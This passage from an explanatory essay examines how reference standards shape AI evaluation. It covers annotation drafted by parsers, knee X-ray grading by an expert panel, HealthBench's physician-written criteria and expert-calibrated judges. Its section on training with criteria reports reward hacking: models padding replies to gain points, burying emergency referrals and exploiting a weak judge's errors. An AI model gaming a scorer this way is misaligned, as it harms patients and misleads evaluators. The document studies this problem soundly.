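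Berzak and colleagues proposed a less laborious version for parsing, in which annotators review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. With their two parsers, only about 13% of the words would need annotating from scratch. They didn't test the proposal, and it would keep the errors the parsers share. Even when both parsers had chosen the same head and an annotator had approved it, the judges preferred the human-made alternative 58% of the time.

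Shared errors may be a bigger problem with language models. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that these models agree more with each other than with human annotators. Schroeder and colleagues saw the same pattern with Llama, which scored 0.44 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's. Drafts from five language models might therefore protect an evaluator from each model's quirks but still favor all five over a different kind of system.

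Adding a second annotator who sees no draft is the remedy that takes the most work. If correcting a draft takes one hour, the second annotator needs about 1.7 more, and someone then has to settle the disagreements. But those disagreements will usually reveal both the parser errors that the first annotator missed and the second annotator's oversights.

Two recent projects use less laborious forms of this protection. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators record their own judgment before they see the model's, as Nathwani did. This requires only one person but misses anything that the person and the model both get wrong. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which repairs two sets of logic problems, annotators corrected the existing answers without seeing the output of the models under test. Those outputs therefore couldn't influence them directly, although the existing answers could have.

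An evaluator who can't afford a second annotator for the whole dataset can have one annotate a random sample without seeing the parser's drafts. Scoring the parser against both the corrected drafts and the unaided annotations of that sample shows how much it gains from having supplied the drafts. If it scores 89% on the corrected drafts and 82% on the unaided annotations, as Turbo roughly did, then a three-point lead over a rival that supplied no drafts isn't evidence that it is the better parser.

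## Knee X-rays read again by an independent radiologist

A classifier can share errors with a gold standard even if no annotator saw its output. If the people who labeled a set of X-rays tended to miss early disease, a classifier trained on their labels will probably miss it too. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, looked for this problem in a study of students who read knee X-rays with a classifier's help. They scored the students' answers against both the dataset's labels and new grades. The paper's subtitle refers to an independent radiologist, but the new grades came from a panel of one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents.

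### The X-rays, the classifier and the students

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 for a healthy joint to 4 for severe disease. The grade depends on bony growths called osteophytes and on how much the space between the bones has narrowed. Grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. Readers often disagree about grades 0, 1 and 2 because the early signs are subtle.

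The 50 X-rays and their original grades came from the public repository of the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study of the disease. By those grades, 25 images were grade 0, 25 were grade 2 or above, and none were grade 1. The classifier, a small neural network, was trained on other images from the repository and their grades, again leaving out grade 1. It classified knees only as having osteoarthritis or not. Baltay and colleagues chose the 50 images so that it would miss eight cases of disease and raise seven false alarms, for 15 errors in total. They wanted an assistant that was credible but wrong often enough to test whether students would notice.

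The 51 students were Hungarian high schoolers aged 15 to 18 with no medical training. They stood in for the non-experts who label medical images for AI developers. Each read all the images in two sessions 28 days apart, one with the classifier and one without. About half used the classifier in the first session. In the session with the classifier, students marked the features they saw, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence. The screen then displayed the classifier's diagnosis, its confidence score and a heatmap of the regions that had influenced it. After seeing these, the students could change their answer.

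### A second set of grades

The researchers set up the panel because a first analysis found that the repository's labels conflicted with the students' collective answers and the classifier's output on some images. Its three members graded the images separately, without seeing the labels, the classifier's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. If all three chose grade 0, or all three chose grade 2 or above, that settled the diagnosis. They discussed the remaining images at a meeting led by another resident.

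| Repository's label | Panel: grade 0 | Panel: grade 1 | Panel: grade 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 (25 images) | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Grade 2 or above (25 images) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel placed 23 of the 50 images in grade 1, which is neither clearly healthy nor clearly diseased. The main analysis left these images out, so the students' scores were based on 21 diseased knees and six healthy ones.

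### The benefit of the classifier

The students were right 60.4% of the time without the classifier and 65.3% with it when scored against the repository's labels. On the panel's 27 clear images, the figures were 78.4% and 80.8%. The table gives the change as an odds ratio, where above 1 means the students did better with the classifier.

| Standard | Images scored | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
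| Repository's labels | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Repository's labels | 27 clear | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository's labels | 23 borderline | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, borderline counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, borderline counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The odds ratios in the first and fourth rows are similar, and the fourth comes from about half as many answers, so comparing these rows doesn't show that better labels made the benefit disappear. On the same 27 images, the repository's labels gave nearly the same result as the panel's. Two further tests also found a small benefit on these images under the panel's grades (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). The last two rows are a fairer test of relabeling, because they keep all 50 images and change only the labels. The estimated benefit shrank under both rules and almost vanished when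 borderline knees counted as healthy.

With the repository's labels as the gold standard, most of the gain came from the borderline images. Seeing the classifier's answer led students to correct 116 mistakes and abandon 26 right answers on these images. On the 27 clear images, they corrected 68 mistakes and abandoned 33 right answers.

The classifier's own accuracy helps explain the difference. Judged by the repository's labels, it was right on 70% of the images, almost ten points better than the unaided students, so a student who always deferred to it would have improved. Judged by the panel's grades on the clear images, it was right on 77.8%, slightly less often than the students, so they could improve there only by judging when to follow it.

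It is hard to tell whether the students improved on the borderline images, because they mostly moved towards labels that the panel didn't endorse. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers a standard is based on are very uncertain, scores may not distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random. For instance, if doctors split evenly between two labels for an image, an expert's label and a coin toss will each match a randomly chosen doctor's label half the time.

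The choice of standard also affected a result about personality. Extraverted students did significantly worse when scored against the repository's labels, but slightly better, though not significantly, when scored against the panel's. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about extraverts. With 51 students and several traits tested, the result could easily be due to chance, but researchers who had used only the repository's labels might have published it as a finding.

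### Over-reliance and the borderline images

Baltay and colleagues counted over-reliance whenever a student's final answer agreed with a wrong prediction. Under the repository's labels, this happened in about 398 of the 2,550 decisions (15.6%). Under the panel's grades, the count depended on how the researchers treated the borderline images.

| Borderline images | Images the classifier got wrong | Over-reliance events | Accepted misses | Accepted false alarms |
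|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6 | 107 | 107 | 0 |
| Counted as healthy | 15 | 354 | 107 | 247 |
| Counted as diseased | 20 | 533 | 533 | 0 |

The classifier had called nine of the borderline knees diseased and 14 healthy. Counting all the borderline knees as healthy makes the nine calls wrong, and counting them all as diseased makes the 14 wrong. From the same student answers, a hospital might conclude that students mostly accept false alarms if it used the first rule, but would conclude that they accept only missed disease if it used the second.

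Most of these events probably weren't reliance. Under the repository's labels, students changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the classifier's prediction, so in at least 339 of the roughly 398 events the student had already made the same mistake alone. Under the panel's grades, students gave up a right answer in at most 40 of the 107 events on clear images. The events where the student was already wrong may only mean that some X-rays are hard for both students and classifiers, although a more skeptical student might have reconsidered.

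### Did the classifier and the labels share errors?

If we treat the panel as correct, the repository mislabeled five diseased knees as healthy. The classifier also missed two of these five (40%), and it missed four of the 16 diseased knees that the repository had labeled correctly (25%). One fewer miss among the five would have reversed the difference, with rates of 20% and 25%.

Baltay and colleagues conclude that their data don't support a shared tendency to miss disease. The data can't rule one out either, because the researchers chose the images to include set numbers of the classifier's misses and false alarms. A better test would draw images at random from the repository, have new readers grade them, and check whether the classifier misses disease more often on images where the original label also missed it. This test would need far more than five mislabeled knees.

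The two shared errors still affected the scoring. Students agreed with the classifier's wrong answer on those two images 51 times, and all 51 counted as appropriate reliance under the repository's labels. Students also agreed with the classifier's correct answer on the other three images 101 times, and these counted as over-reliance under the same labels.

### Whether the panel can replace the labels

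The panel's members often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether the knee had osteoarthritis, though their grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, without a fixed rule, and sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical sets of individual grades. The paper gives no comparable figures for the repository's readers, so it doesn't show which group was more reliable.

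The panel may have been more inclined to see disease. Its average grade was 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the repository. All five clear reversals went from healthy to diseased, but chance could explain that (p = 0.063). The sample also made reversals in the other direction less likely, because all 25 knees labeled healthy were close to the dividing line, while ten of the 25 labeled diseased were grade 3 or 4. No knees in the sample were labeled grade 1, so every grade 1 the panel gave was a disagreement.

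Another weakness is that there were only six healthy knees. Someone who called every clear image diseased would have been right 77.8% of the time, nearly as often as the unaided students. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the scores for diseased and healthy knees. By this measure, the classifier raised the students' accuracy by 4.6 points under the panel's grades, almost the same as the 4.9 points under the repository's labels. But nearly all of the 4.6-point gain came from the healthy knees, where the students' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.4%. The classifier happened to be right about all six, so a different six could have given a very different result.

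One radiologist and two residents are therefore enough to cast doubt on a dataset's labels, but not to replace them. Baltay and colleagues call their grades a "Platinum Standard" but accept that they are a competing expert opinion, not a demonstrated improvement. Their strongest result is that the conclusions about the students depended on which of the two expert standards was used. An outcome standard might help choose between them. For example, later X-rays of the same patients could show which borderline knees got worse, although a knee that worsened could still have been healthy when it was first X-rayed.

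### Expert panels and incorporation bias

A panel of three is typical of medical research. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* covers 81 studies published up to 2012. Of the 63 that reported panel size, 29 used panels of two, 18 used panels of three, and the largest panel had nine members. Panels made their decisions together in 51 studies, while 17 combined the members' individual judgments. Only 17 of the 81 gave a figure for how reproducible the diagnoses were.

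Incorporation bias arises when a test's result helps make the standard used to judge it, as happened with the edited parse trees and translations. A panel can introduce this bias by looking at the result of the test under study. In the medical review, 53 studies reported whether they had withheld any results from the panel. The panel did not see the result of the test under study in 23 of them, and saw all the available patient data in 21.

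Withholding the test from the panel can make the panel's diagnoses less accurate. Suppose a panel is unsure about 20 patients, and the test is right about 15 of them. If the panel follows the test whenever it is unsure, the test scores 20 out of 20. If the panel has to guess without the test, the test will agree with about ten of the 20 guesses. The first standard overrates the test and the second underrates it, but the first contains more correct diagnoses (15 compared with about ten).

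In two studies in the review, the panels made one diagnosis before seeing the test's result and another afterwards, much as Nathwani did with his two sheets. The researchers could then see how much the test had influenced the panels.

Baltay's panel never saw the classifier's output, so incorporation bias could not affect its grades. The influence ran the other way with the repository's labels, which had helped make the classifier. A test and a standard can also overlap without either directly influencing the other. A study of nociplastic pain, which comes from changes in how the nervous system processes pain, compared diagnostic criteria with an expert panel's classification, which was finished before the criteria were published. Even so, the researchers conceded in *Reply to Schouten et al.* (2026) that both relied on similar ideas about the condition, which may have inflated the agreement.

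Many evaluations of medical software still have no panel of clinicians. According to *Symptom checkers*, a 2026 paper on programs that suggest diagnoses to the public, such a panel should review what happened to each user after a set period. Of nine studies that used real patients and were not limited to a particular topic, seven recruited people at healthcare facilities and took the diagnoses from their records. This leaves out people who stayed at home on a program's advice, some of whom may have been seriously ill.

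### Majority vote or adjudication

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of combining three retina specialists' grades for 1,813 photographs: a majority vote on their independent grades, and adjudication, in which the specialists discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

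The consensus found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. The majority vote had found it in 185 of these, or 88.1%, and individual specialists in 74% to 82%. The majority vote also found it in ten photographs where the consensus did not. As with Nathwani's opinion in the Pathfinder tests, the consensus was the standard, so the majority vote could not score higher than it.

We have good reason to trust some of the corrections. Dust on a camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, but once the specialists compared notes, they could recognize the same spot in several photographs. In other cases, they resolved a disagreement by defining the boundary between two grades more precisely. This made their grades more consistent, but another panel might have put the boundary elsewhere. The specialists said they had been more precise than doctors are in everyday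 practice.

Krause and colleagues also scored three versions of a Google classifier against both standards. Each score is an area under the curve, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen photograph showing the disease above a randomly chosen one without it.

| Standard | Original classifier | With sharper images | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
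| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The final version improved more against the consensus than against the vote, perhaps because the consensus was better at detecting real progress. But the researchers had also tuned the final version on 3,737 photographs graded by the same adjudication procedure, so it may have learned some of that procedure's conventions. The test photographs came from different patients, so the classifier couldn't have memorized their grades, but learning the conventions could still have raised its score against the consensus.

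Some recent studies avoid adjudication. For *Ran Score* (2026), a measure of how well AI writes radiology reports, six chest radiologists labeled findings in 450 reports independently, and at least four had to agree. No senior reader could overrule the others. The paper says this standard preserves the variability of clinical practice, but the final labels don't record how the votes split. The researchers also excluded uncertain cases, as Baltay and colleagues did in their main analysis.

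The better method depends on why the experts disagree. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends adjudication where one reader must be wrong, and keeping the disagreement where clinicians can defend different answers. If readers disagree about a speck of dust, one of them must be wrong, but clinicians can often defend different grades for a knee that falls between 0 and 2.

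### Reporting the standard

Researchers now have guidelines for describing these choices. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires researchers to report who labeled the data, why they chose the standard, whether its assessors saw the AI's results, and how they handled indeterminate cases, which would have included the borderline knees.

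Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, also ask researchers to report the standard's known biases and how much annotators differ from each other and from their own earlier answers. They prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" and "gold standard" because the labels may be uncertain. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends in draft guidance from January 2025 that the labeling of AI devices describe the criteria and expertise used to set the standard.

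Researchers often leave such details out. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 items for reporting expert panels and checked 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 against them. On average, the studies omitted a third of the items, and most did not report how well their experts agreed. Baltay and colleagues did report their panel's low agreement and the results under each rule for borderline images, so readers can see how fragile some of their conclusions are.

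*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* requires an adjudicated standard, set in advance and independently of the system under test. If the standard falls short, the paper, like Mermel, recommends that researchers report agreement instead of accuracy. Baltay's panel worked independently of the classifier, but the researchers set it up after they had seen the students' answers. By that rule, the students' 80.8% with the classifier measures how often they agreed with the panel, not how often they were right.

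## Language models scored by experts' criteria

A radiologist grading a knee chooses one of five grades, but a doctor answering a worried parent could write many good replies. Evaluators of language models therefore often ask experts for criteria stating what a reply to a particular message should contain or avoid, instead of a reference answer. Another language model then checks each reply against this list, which researchers call a rubric. Evaluators can reuse the criteria on new systems without recruiting the experts again. A model can also outscore the experts who wrote the criteria, which is impossible when the experts' own answers are the standard.

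### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for the model to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, language models generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians wrote. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance and realism, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

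Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the scoring with a reply from their own company's medical assistant. A doctor writes that a patient with hemophilia, a disorder that stops blood from clotting normally, is bleeding into a joint. The doctor has replaced the missing clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping.

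| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the doctor to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the doctor to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with specific doses | +8 | No | 0 |

The score is the total earned divided by the sum of the positive points. Here that is −3/25, which becomes zero because HealthBench doesn't allow negative scores.

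This reply lost 20 points by leaving out the call for help, because it missed the first criterion and met the second. With an early call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 68%. If it had added the doses but still left out the call, it would have scored 5/25, or 20%. A reply can therefore earn points for detail even if it omits the advice the patient needs most.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides which criteria a reply meets. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with physicians' on 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had validated and which apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the 60,896 physician judgments from this comparison. The physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate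 would disagree in about 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

As with MYCIN's judges, differences in the physicians' strictness explained very little of the variation in their verdicts (2.4%). Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians were more likely to disagree when a conversation left out information or was ambiguous, but not when the medical question itself was uncertain. OpenAI could therefore reduce the disagreement slightly by writing clearer conversations.

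This check shows how consistently graders apply a criterion, but not whether the criterion is medically sound. It also didn't cover the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

### Doctors with and without the models' replies

OpenAI also had physicians write replies, some unaided and some after seeing models' replies, and scored them all with the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the unaided replies scored lowest. Physicians could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but they had lost this advantage by April 2025, when unedited replies from two newer models, o3 and GPT-4.1, scored at least as high as the physicians' in all five areas that OpenAI measured.

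The unaided replies resemble Heckerman's descriptive standard and the edited ones resemble his informed standard, but OpenAI scored both as entries in the test instead of using them as the answer key. If an evaluator had used the edited replies as the key, the September 2024 key would have contained improvements that the models had missed. By April 2025, the key would have been little better than the models' drafts, at least by HealthBench's criteria, and a model's score would have mostly measured how much of its draft the physicians had kept.

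The scores don't show why the physicians stopped improving the replies. The drafts may have had little left to correct, or the physicians may have trusted fluent drafts and overlooked their mistakes, as the students correcting parse trees did. OpenAI could test this by planting known mistakes in some drafts and counting how many the physicians catch.

National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) suggests that physicians' weak results show the test measures more than memorized knowledge. A simpler explanation is that doctors write less. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in a chatbot's style.

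Zheng and colleagues found a similar result in China. Physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 cases, and other physicians marked the answers against 30 physician-written criteria per case. The answers met only 34% of the criteria. GPT-5.1 marked the answers of eleven language models on the full set of 2,500 cases, and the models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria. The physicians' low score probably means that the criteria describe a more exhaustive answer than most doctors consider necessary. A longer answer may give the patient something useful that a busy doctor would leave out, but it can also earn points for unnecessary material.

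### Later scores and criticisms

In 2025 OpenAI published scores for several of its models on the full test and two subsets. The Hard subset has 1,000 conversations that models of the time handled badly, and the Consensus subset uses only the 34 shared criteria.

| Model | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 64.1% | 40.3% | 96.5% |
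| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o already did well on the Consensus subset, the criteria that several physicians had validated, so most of the later gain in points came from the other criteria. The subset can now do little to separate good models. The smaller version of GPT-5 beat the larger one on it by 0.8 points, which means little when physicians disagree on more than a fifth of the cases.

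In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which a clinician consults a model. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians reviewed every example. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that the new version adjusts scores for length.

OpenAI again compared models with doctors, but this time the doctors had internet access and no time limit. The doctors scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product OpenAI was introducing, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1.

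This is better evidence than the 2025 comparison, because the doctors could look things up and long answers had less of an advantage. Also, about a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which probably lowered the models' scores more than the doctors'. But only OpenAI's product was far ahead of the doctors, and OpenAI had designed the test. The other models scored from about eight points below the doctors to four points above them.

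*GAPS* (2025) says that the physicians who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria didn't explain why one point matters more than another or link the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. In the hemophilia case, for example, nothing explains why specific doses are worth more than fluids. If the reply had lost 5 points instead of 10 for failing to direct the doctor to emergency help, it would have scored 8% instead of zero.

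*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a critique by Kenyan researchers, who say that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and makes Western assumptions about care. They proposed criteria based on clinical guidelines from Kenya, South Africa and the World Health Organization, but haven't tested any models against them. HealthBench does include conversations that test whether a model adapts its advice to local conditions. The dispute is partly about who decides what counts as good adaptation, and a Kenyan doctor can at least check the proposed criteria against the published guidelines.

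### Training a model on the criteria

Developers also use criteria to train models through reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a message, a judge scores them, and the training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model may learn better medicine or just the easiest ways to score points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical criteria from RubricHub, a public collection, and then tested it on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" was its score on the criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" was its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were kept out of training. One of these is whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly.

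| Version of the model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with shorter replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

The ordinary training raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in text.

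To find out what affected the score, the researchers edited the untrained model's replies to 300 cases. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and still score higher. The hemophilia reply could have gained points similarly by adding doses.

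Making the replies 42% shorter barely improved appropriateness, so HealthBench Professional's adjustment for length may not prevent this problem. Grouping related criteria and giving points only for meeting a whole group helped more, recovering about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Other tests have rules with a similar aim. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, counts a model's work on a patient's record as successful only if it passes both the automatic checks and the criteria. Zheng and colleagues give no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria.

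Language models did all the scoring in this experiment, so the fall in appropriateness is not a clinical finding. But two judge models from different developers also compared the replies without seeing any criteria, and preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the same reversal with another model. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained version on 85.8% of medical prompts, while judges without them preferred the untrained version on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the content of the criteria. About 90% of the points rewarded a reply for including something, compared with 76% in HealthBench, and few penalized errors or padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes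 the reversal to adding the points up. Both explanations could be right, because grouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss.

A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak judge, then had three stronger judges check the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. The stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. When they trained with a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

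A higher HealthBench score could therefore reflect better medical advice or more practice with this kind of list. OpenAI has published the test data, but a developer could gain from such practice without them, since the model in the first experiment raised its coverage after training on a different collection. To detect the problem, evaluators need to hold out both the test questions and a different kind of assessment, such as blind comparisons by doctors who haven't seen the criteria.

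### A judge calibrated to experts' reasoning

HealthBench's physicians wrote down what a reply should contain. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to capture how experts reach their verdicts, and built automated judges to apply the same reasoning. They first used these judges to evaluate AI responses about news and politics.

The project team showed senior experts the same AI responses and asked them to explain their assessments in detail. A small group within the project turned the recurring steps in these explanations into written "editorial standards". Other experts then labeled responses according to these standards, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted each automated judge to match the labels as closely as possible. The standards stayed fixed during this last stage, so the team couldn't change what counted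 as a good source to suit the judge.

One judge assesses the sources a response cites. It sorts them into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and flags outlets under state control. A formula from the expert panel converts these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Another judge assesses neutrality with a flowchart that starts from the user's request. If the user asks for an argument for one side, the model counts as neutral if it writes the argument and fails if it refuses. If the user asks what a government should do, the response has to present the competing positions fairly.

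The table shows results on test items that the team held out while adjusting the judges. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, corrects for chance. The team wanted an alpha of at least 0.67.

| Standard | Test items | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | Judge's agreement with the final labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled source | 147 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
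| Neutrality | 159 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 99 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judges match expert consensus about as well as the experts match each other. But alpha and F1 are different scales, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable. A rough conversion is possible for neutrality. About 62% of the test responses failed the standard, so an alpha of 0.72 means the two experts disagreed on about 13% of responses. The senior expert had to side with one of them each time, so on average each expert differed from the final label on 6% or 7% of responses. The judge differed on 14%, about twice as often. The experts' own verdicts helped determine the final labels, which gave them an advantage. A fairer comparison would be with a third expert who took no part in the labeling.

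### Better judgment or closer imitation

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the value of the experts' guidance by having two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build their own judges of source quality. Each agent received a short task description and some examples, but no expert labels, and could revise its judge once. The calibrated judge also used Claude Code, so the first two columns differ mainly in the expert guidance.

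| Agreement with the experts | Calibrated Claude | Uncalibrated Claude | Uncalibrated Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detection of bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole responses (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in a response's score (points) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The calibrated judge was closer to the experts than the uncalibrated agents were on every measure, though even its ranking of whole responses was only weakly related to the experts' ranking. The gap was widest in detecting bad sources, but the experts defined bad sources by their own categories, including commercial content, informal sources, state-controlled outlets and outlets writing outside their field. The uncalibrated agents had no way of knowing this definition. Each had also invented its own scale from 1 to 5, which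 could have increased its error on a scale of 100 points.

The ranking of sources is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on the scale. Codex scored 0.59 on it without access to any expert labels. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering can't replace the experts' reasoning, but they didn't try giving an uncalibrated model the written standards. That would have shown how much of the gain came from the standards and how much from calibrating the model to the labels.

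The two experts who labeled the source-quality items had not helped write the standards, and the judge had not seen the test items during calibration. But the experts and the judge all followed the same standards, so the test applied the same rules to new items. As in Pathfinder, a standard built on one method's principles favors that method, and the calibrated judge had learned those principles. Its advantage shows that it imitates the panel more closely, but not that the sources it prefers are more reliable.

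Evaluators could use an outcome standard for source ratings, for example by checking whether claims from low-rated sources turn out to be false more often. Neutrality is harder to check because no later event shows whether a response was neutral. An evaluator could ask a second panel to write its own standards and see whether the judge still agreed with that panel. Goldfarb and colleagues say it is an open question whether an equally qualified panel would have given them different labels.

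Goldfarb and colleagues also make a serious case for relying on experts. One reason is that experts know more about their field. A layperson may judge medical advice by its tone or length, while a clinician notices whether it addresses an emergency. Two language models can agree that a response is balanced without either matching a specialist's view. Psychologists have found that experts' intuition is reliable where a field has regular patterns and experts get frequent feedback. Simple rules have often beaten experts' unstructured judgment, and Goldfarb and colleagues take this as a reason to turn expertise into explicit procedures, as they have done.

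Their other argument is about accountability. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own models, just as companies can't audit their own accounts and drug makers can't approve their own drugs, and that regulators seldom have the expertise to write the tests. They keep their test questions secret so that companies can't train on them, but they publish their standards, so a critic can point to the rule about one-sided arguments and explain what is wrong with it. When a language model invents its own scale, there is no comparable record of whose values it applies.

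The argument from knowledge is strongest in fields such as medicine, where doctors often find out whether they were right. It is weaker for political neutrality, where experts get no such feedback, and Goldfarb and colleagues themselves cite research showing that expertise breaks down in long-range political prediction. The argument from accountability works better there. If people from different parties have agreed on a public rule, we may want a judge that simply follows it. Closely imitating the expert panel is then a merit, provided the public accepts the panel.

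### When models know more than the experts

Experts can still assess a model that writes better answers than they do, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. On HealthBench Professional, doctors scored 43.7 on criteria that other doctors had written. But as models improve, mistakes in the criteria matter more.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares 1,135 of HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash for the comparison and inspected the results by hand. They set aside 150 criteria about matters such as formatting. Of the other 985, the guidelines supported 881, contradicted 28 and didn't mention 67. For the last nine, according to the guidelines, evidence was lacking or experts disagreed.

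Some of the 28 contradictions may not be errors, since a guideline can be out of date or unsuitable for a particular patient. After allowing for mistakes in their own method, the researchers lowered their estimate of the share of supported criteria from 89% to 86%.

Suppose that physicians write 1,000 equally weighted criteria and 28 of them are wrong. A weak model that meets 500 of the criteria has hundreds of real faults, so the 28 wrong ones hardly affect its score. They matter more for strong models. A model that is always right meets only the 972 correct criteria and scores 97.2%. A second model that shares the physicians' 28 mistakes and fails 22 of the correct criteria scores 97.8%. The test ranks the second model higher, although it makes 50 mistakes and the first makes none.

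Evaluators could ask doctors to review every criterion that the best models fail. Some doctors would recognize their colleagues' mistakes, but others might defer to a persuasive model. By April 2025, HealthBench's physicians were no longer improving the newer models' replies. A safer review would give doctors the guideline or the trial results, so they could rely on more than the model's answer and their own first opinion.

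## How the cases compare, and what a small sample changes

Neither version of Pathfinder could outscore Nathwani, because his own answers were the standard. On HealthBench, however, a language model can outscore the physicians who wrote the criteria. The table compares the main cases on this and other points.

| Case | Who made the standard | What they had seen | What it could favor | Test cases | Could a system outscore them? |
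|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN, second blood infection study | Ten specialists, five from Stanford | Patients' charts up to the treatment decision, then MYCIN's advice | Stanford's prescribing habits | 15 | Unknown, because they didn't grade each other |
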